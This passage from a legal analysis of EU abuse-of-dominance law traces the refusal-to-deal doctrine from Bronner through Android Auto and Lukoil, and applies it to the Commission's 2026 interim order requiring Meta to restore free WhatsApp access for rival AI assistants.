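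*Ufex* is more difficult for him, because the Court held that the Commission can still act with a view to "eliminating or neutralising" anticompetitive effects that continue after the conduct has stopped. Ibáñez Colomo interprets this through *Continental Can*, the precedent the Court cited, in which a dominant packaging company bought a competitor. A purchase happens once, but its effects last as long as the buyer keeps the business. Only a sale could effectively end such an infringement, so in his view a forced sale would have been equivalent to an order to stop.

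His interpretation of *AKZO* is convincing because the Court addressed the point directly. In *Ufex*, he relies on the source of a broadly worded passage to read it narrowly, and another lawyer could reasonably give the words more weight. He acknowledges that the Court has never decided whether a remedy can go beyond ending the infringement. It might have decided this in *Lithuanian Railways*, where a state railway had removed a stretch of track and the Commission suggested rebuilding it as one possible remedy. The railway did not challenge that part of the decision in its appeal to the Court of Justice.

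He also accepts that the arguments for restorative remedies "have force". In fast-moving markets that tend towards concentration, merely ending an infringement may achieve little. The dominant firm pays its fine and keeps the position it gained unlawfully, which does little to deter others from doing the same.

His main objection is practical. Even well-funded authorities have struggled to design simpler remedies for digital markets, and restoration would also require them to work out what the market was like before the infringement and how to recreate those conditions. He believes competition law loses credibility when people expect more from it than it can deliver, a concern he had also raised about the DMA.

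Equal treatment is another difficulty, because an authority would need a reason to demand restoration from one company but not from another. In the ice cream cases *Langnese-Iglo* and *Schöller*, the EU courts enforced this principle against the Commission, refusing to let it ban two manufacturers from making future exclusive contracts that their competitors remained free to sign.

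## Access to dominant platforms and AI markets

An order to share property with a competitor is one of the most intrusive measures under Article 102. A company may have spent years building a pipeline, a database or an operating system that rivals want to use instead of building their own. If the company keeps them out, lawyers call this a refusal to deal. Ibáñez Colomo has written repeatedly about when such a refusal is unlawful, and the Court of Justice changed the test in 2025. The change already affects AI, because some people use AI assistants through another company's platform.

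### The *Bronner* conditions

The leading case dates from 1998. Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, a small Austrian daily, and wanted a much larger newspaper group, Mediaprint, to carry it on its home-delivery rounds for a fee. The Court of Justice held that a refusal like Mediaprint's would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, the dominant firm had no objective justification, and access was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

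Indispensability is usually the hardest condition to prove. Bronner could sell *Der Standard* by post and through shops and kiosks, even if readers found these less convenient. The paper was too small to pay for its own delivery rounds, but this did not make Mediaprint's network indispensable. Bronner had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for newspapers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's.

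Writing on Chillin'Competition in March 2025, Ibáñez Colomo gave two reasons for this high bar. A duty to deal interferes with a firm's property and freedom of contract. It can also weaken the incentive to invest and innovate, because a firm gains less from building something it will have to share. The Court had therefore accepted less competition in the short term in the hope of more innovation later.

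### Working backwards from the remedy

In cases about access, the Court required indispensability in *CBEM-Telemarketing* and *Bronner*, but not in *Telefónica* or *TeliaSonera*, two telecoms cases about narrow margins like those in *Deutsche Telekom*. In December 2019, Ibáñez Colomo introduced a paper about this difference on Chillin'Competition and said that the case law was clearer than most commentators conceded. The paper was published in 2020 as *Indispensability and abuse of dominance* in the journal he co-edits.

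His explanation depends on what the authority would have to order. In *Commercial Solvents*, a firm had to supply a third party on terms that the authority determined. In *Magill* and *IMS Health*, the owners of intellectual property had to start licensing it. These orders changed how the firms did business, so indispensability was part of the legal test. A telecoms company that squeezes its rivals' margins already deals with them, and an order to stop is enough. According to Chillin'Competition's *Indispensability and Article 102 TFEU* (2020), it matters little whether the conduct can be called a "refusal".

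He found support in *Van den Bergh Foods*, a case about a company that lent freezers to Irish shops on condition that they stocked only its ice cream in them. The company invoked *Bronner*, but the General Court replied that the company only had to give up the exclusivity, not hand over an asset or sign contracts with anyone it had not chosen. The law firm Bristows, in its *Clip of the month*, describes his method as working backwards from the remedy to the test.

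This accounts for the older cases well, but an authority has some freedom in wording a remedy. In *Google Shopping* the Commission told Google to treat competing price-comparison services the same as its own. A lawyer could call that an order to stop discriminating, or an order to give rivals space on a redesigned results page. While the case was before the courts, Chillin'Competition's *Indispensability in Google Shopping* (2021) accepted that both answers on indispensability seemed defensible.

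### Self-preferencing

*Google Shopping* also made "self-preferencing" a common term in competition law. It means that a platform treats its own products more favourably than rivals' products. Ibáñez Colomo thought the term explained very little. In July 2020 he wrote on Chillin'Competition that favouring an affiliate is in itself "a manifestation of competition on the merits", that is, of normal competition. Companies often combine two activities so that one can help the other, and customers may benefit.

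In the finished article, *Self-Preferencing*, he added that the term is not a sound legal or economic category. It could cover both ordinary tying, where a firm sells one product only with another, and cases where an authority would have to interfere with a product's design or a firm's business model. He asked what would limit such interventions if authorities stopped requiring indispensability, and wanted them at least to keep a robust assessment of effects.

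Self-preferencing remains hard to define. Another article, *Self-Preferencing*, due to appear in the same journal in 2026, compares the concept to Zelig, the Woody Allen character who takes on the appearance of those around him. It predicts that AI services will intensify concern about the practice.

### *Google Shopping* and *Android Auto*

In 2017, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own price-comparison service prominently while its algorithms demoted rival services. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024. It found an abuse in the particular circumstances but did not treat self-preferencing as abusive in every case, which fits Ibáñez Colomo's view that labelling conduct "self-preferencing" proves nothing by itself. The Court also held that the Commission did not have to prove indispensability, because Google had given its rivals access on unfair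 terms rather than refusing it outright.

Ibáñez Colomo believes that the Court kept to its earlier approach in that judgment and abandoned it five months later in *Android Auto*. Android Auto shows phone apps on a car's built-in screen. Enel X, part of an Italian energy group, wanted Android Auto to work with JuicePass, its app for charging electric cars, but Google refused. In April 2021 the Italian competition authority ruled against Google. *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (Castillo de la Torre, 2025), slides by a senior Commission lawyer speaking personally, notes that the authority had tried to fit its analysis into *Bronner*. The authority considered access indispensable because drivers had no convenient and safe alternative.

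Italy's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the indispensability condition. The Court replied that the condition did not apply because Google had developed Android Auto with third-party use in mind. Refusing access could be an abuse even if access only made the app more attractive to consumers. Alessia D'Amico of Utrecht University explains that Google could still refuse access that would compromise security or was technically impossible. If Google had to develop a new template for the app, it could take a reasonable time and ask for a fair financial contribution.

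Ibáñez Colomo objects that this contradicts the facts of *Magill*. The broadcasters in that case wanted to keep weekly programme listings for themselves but licensed daily listings to newspapers free of charge. Although they had opened the listings to third parties for one purpose, the Court still required indispensability when a publisher wanted them for another. He argues that after *Android Auto*, a firm that opens an asset for one use can no longer rely on the indispensability condition for any use. He also notes that Google might have to modify its platform for a rival, which goes further than a duty to deal.

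Ibáñez Colomo (2025) argued in *How Android Auto Reshapes the Law of Refusal to Deal* that *Bronner* would probably have been decided differently under *Android Auto*, because Mediaprint was already delivering another publisher's newspaper.

D'Amico's account suggests a way to reconcile the cases. Android Auto was built as a platform for outside apps, and those apps make it more valuable. A duty to admit one more therefore does little to discourage investment. The broadcasters in *Magill* had not created their listings as a platform for others. A future court could use that difference to preserve *Magill*, although a company's earlier dealings are often the best evidence of what it built an asset for.

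Ibáñez Colomo accepts that the indispensability requirement may have been too strict for fast-moving industries, but he worries that product design decisions, which authorities rarely questioned before, could become almost presumptively unlawful. He expects the analysis of effects to be the main safeguard. The Court said in *Android Auto* that an authority needs "tangible evidence" of actual or potential effects, and that the dominant firm gets the benefit of any doubt.

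He also thinks the judgment applies outside the digital sector, though he acknowledges that others disagree. It is also unclear what counts as an open platform. If a company lets outside developers write apps for its operating system but does not license the system to other phone makers, he considers it debatable whether a phone maker seeking a licence would have to meet the *Bronner* conditions.

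### *Lukoil* and the utilities

In February 2026 Ibáñez Colomo restated the new rule more narrowly on Chillin'Competition. The strict conditions now matter only when sharing an asset would "fundamentally alter" the dominant firm's "economic model". A company that already runs a partially open platform will find this hard to show.

He was writing about *Lukoil*, a judgment from late 2025. A Bulgarian court had asked whether the *Bronner* conditions protect infrastructure developed with State aid. He would have expected the answer to be no, because a duty to share infrastructure that taxpayers helped pay for should not discourage private investment. The Commission already requires broadband networks built with State aid to offer wholesale access to competitors.

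The Court instead asked whether the owner had acquired the infrastructure at a price and on conditions set by a competitive procedure. If so, the owner can rely on *Bronner* despite the public funding. Ibáñez Colomo concluded that the scope of the refusal to deal doctrine had narrowed for digital platforms and widened for utilities such as telecoms, energy and rail, where established companies often use publicly funded networks. In his view, the case law had moved in line with the authorities' enforcement priorities.

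The Court's answer has a better economic justification than he allows. A buyer who pays a competitive price for a former state asset has also made an investment, and bidders would offer less if they expected to share the asset later. The protection for utilities also has limits. In *Lithuanian Railways*, the Court had already held that *Bronner* does not cover infrastructure that the state paid for and the dominant firm does not own. These limits may change again in a pending case about a Bulgarian gas pipeline, in which an Advocate General advised the Court in April 2026 that *Bronner* could still apply despite the public funding.

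### The *Android* judgment of July 2026

*Android* concerned the conditions Google attached to its apps on Android phones. Ibáñez Colomo called the judgment one of the most consequential in at least a decade, and made three points about it on 23 July 2026.

He argued that the Court has treated dominance as exceptional since the 1970s and has drawn legal consequences from that. In *Android*, he argued, it treated dominance in digital markets as "the exceptional within the exceptional" and adjusted the law further.

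His second point concerned "competition on the merits", a concept that Google and other dominant firms had revived in the hope that authorities would also have to prove a departure from normal competition. The Court accepted the concept, but Ibáñez Colomo thinks it has not meaningfully narrowed Article 102 and has made the law less certain. German legal scholars stopped using it as a working concept in the 1950s, and he expects the same to happen again. He had used the phrase himself in 2020 to defend self-preferencing. This does not necessarily contradict his criticism, since conduct can be a normal part of competition even if "normal" is too vague to serve as a legal test.

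He also expects disputes about causation. An authority must show that the dominant firm's conduct caused the harmful effects, and this can be difficult in digital markets, where a leading product may gain users for several reasons.

### Meta, WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

The Commission's case against Meta is a direct test of the new law. In May 2022 Meta opened the WhatsApp for Business API, which lets companies of any size message their customers on WhatsApp from their own software. AI companies then used it to offer their assistants inside WhatsApp. The Spanish-founded assistant Luzia arrived in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Perplexity.

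On 15 October 2025 Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants other than its own, Meta AI, from the interface. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones. The Commission opened an investigation on 4 December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. On 4 March 2026 Meta replaced the ban with a fee, which providers pay for each message their assistants send. The fee ranges from €0.0490 to €0.1323, depending on the user's country.

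On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days. The order was an interim measure, which the Commission can impose before an investigation ends if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes it as only the second such order under the current regulation. The order lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, until June 2029.

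Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, feared that the market could tip towards one company before the investigation ended (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

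Ibáñez Colomo's posts on *Android Auto*, *Lukoil* and *Android* do not discuss AI assistants, and his LSE publication list has no title on AI. Applying his reading to the WhatsApp case is therefore an inference, not his stated opinion.

The Commission would probably struggle to meet the *Bronner* test. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity have their own apps and websites, so WhatsApp is a convenient route to users but not the only one. Losing it would hardly eliminate all competition from them. Luzia may depend on WhatsApp much more, but *Der Standard* was also too small to build its own delivery network, and the Court did not accept that as a reason to require access.

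Under *Android Auto*, the Commission has a much better case. Meta developed the interface for other businesses and had admitted AI assistants to it, so the Commission does not need the most disputed part of Ibáñez Colomo's reading, that opening a platform for one use removes the indispensability condition for all others. Italy's competition authority had already adopted the Court's wording in its proceedings against Meta, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access*.

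Lawyers at Steptoe nevertheless expected the main case to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable or merely attractive, although they thought a withdrawal of access was easier to challenge than a first refusal. They wrote before the Commission published its full decision on 20 October 2026. Schrepel (2026) reports in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* that the Commission set aside the test for refusals in that decision and stated that "access does not need to be indispensable". Of the 676 Commission decisions that Schrepel analysed, only this one cites *Android Auto*.

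The finding is provisional, but it is consistent with Ibáñez Colomo's account of how far the law has moved. In older cases such as *Commercial Solvents*, the Court and the Commission considered a firm's earlier supply within the refusal to deal test. Here, as Schrepel points out, Meta's earlier openness determined which test applied. The result also differs from what Ibáñez Colomo's 2019 criterion, which is based on the remedy, would suggest. The Commission required Meta to deal with competitors at a price of zero, which looks like an order to share. Ribera described it as asking Meta to return to its earlier practice, which sounds more like an order to stop. Both descriptions are reasonable, and it is hard to choose between them using the 2019 criterion.

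Meta could still argue that unlimited free messages for AI companies would fundamentally alter the economic model of a product for which other businesses pay. The Commission replies that Meta had already made the business decision to grant access. The order may be more vulnerable on price. Schrepel found no earlier Commission order under Article 102 that set a price of zero, and the Commission has not said what fee would be lawful. *Android Auto* allows a fair contribution to the cost of developing a template, so free access need not be permanent.

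The Commission will also have to prove its case to the full standard in the main investigation. If Meta AI gains users, the ban may be the cause, but so may Meta's decision to build its assistant into an app that people open every day. Ibáñez Colomo expects this kind of dispute about causation after *Android*. The EU courts could also suspend the interim order. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, and the EU judges suspended them within months.

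### The DMA and AI partnerships

Meta is a gatekeeper, but none of its DMA duties covered the case. The Steptoe lawyers note that the duty to open messaging services benefits competing messaging providers, not AI assistants that want to use the business interface. The Commission has had more room to act against Google. In July 2026, a month after the Meta order, it issued binding DMA measures on rival AI assistants' access to Android, according to Hausfeld. The DMA can therefore apply to AI through a gatekeeper's operating system duties, even if those duties were not originally created for AI.

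Competition authorities have found it harder to apply merger control to AI partnerships, which are investment, cloud or licensing deals between large technology companies and AI developers that stop short of a takeover. EU merger review requires lasting control, meaning decisive influence over another firm's strategy, and a large investment or a long cloud contract may not provide it. In June 2024 the Commission announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so it could not review their partnership as a merger. Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI* reports that no UK or EU merger review of an AI partnership has led to conditions or a prohibition. Articles 101 and 102 can still apply to the terms of these deals, for example if an exclusive contract prevents an AI developer from working with other cloud providers.
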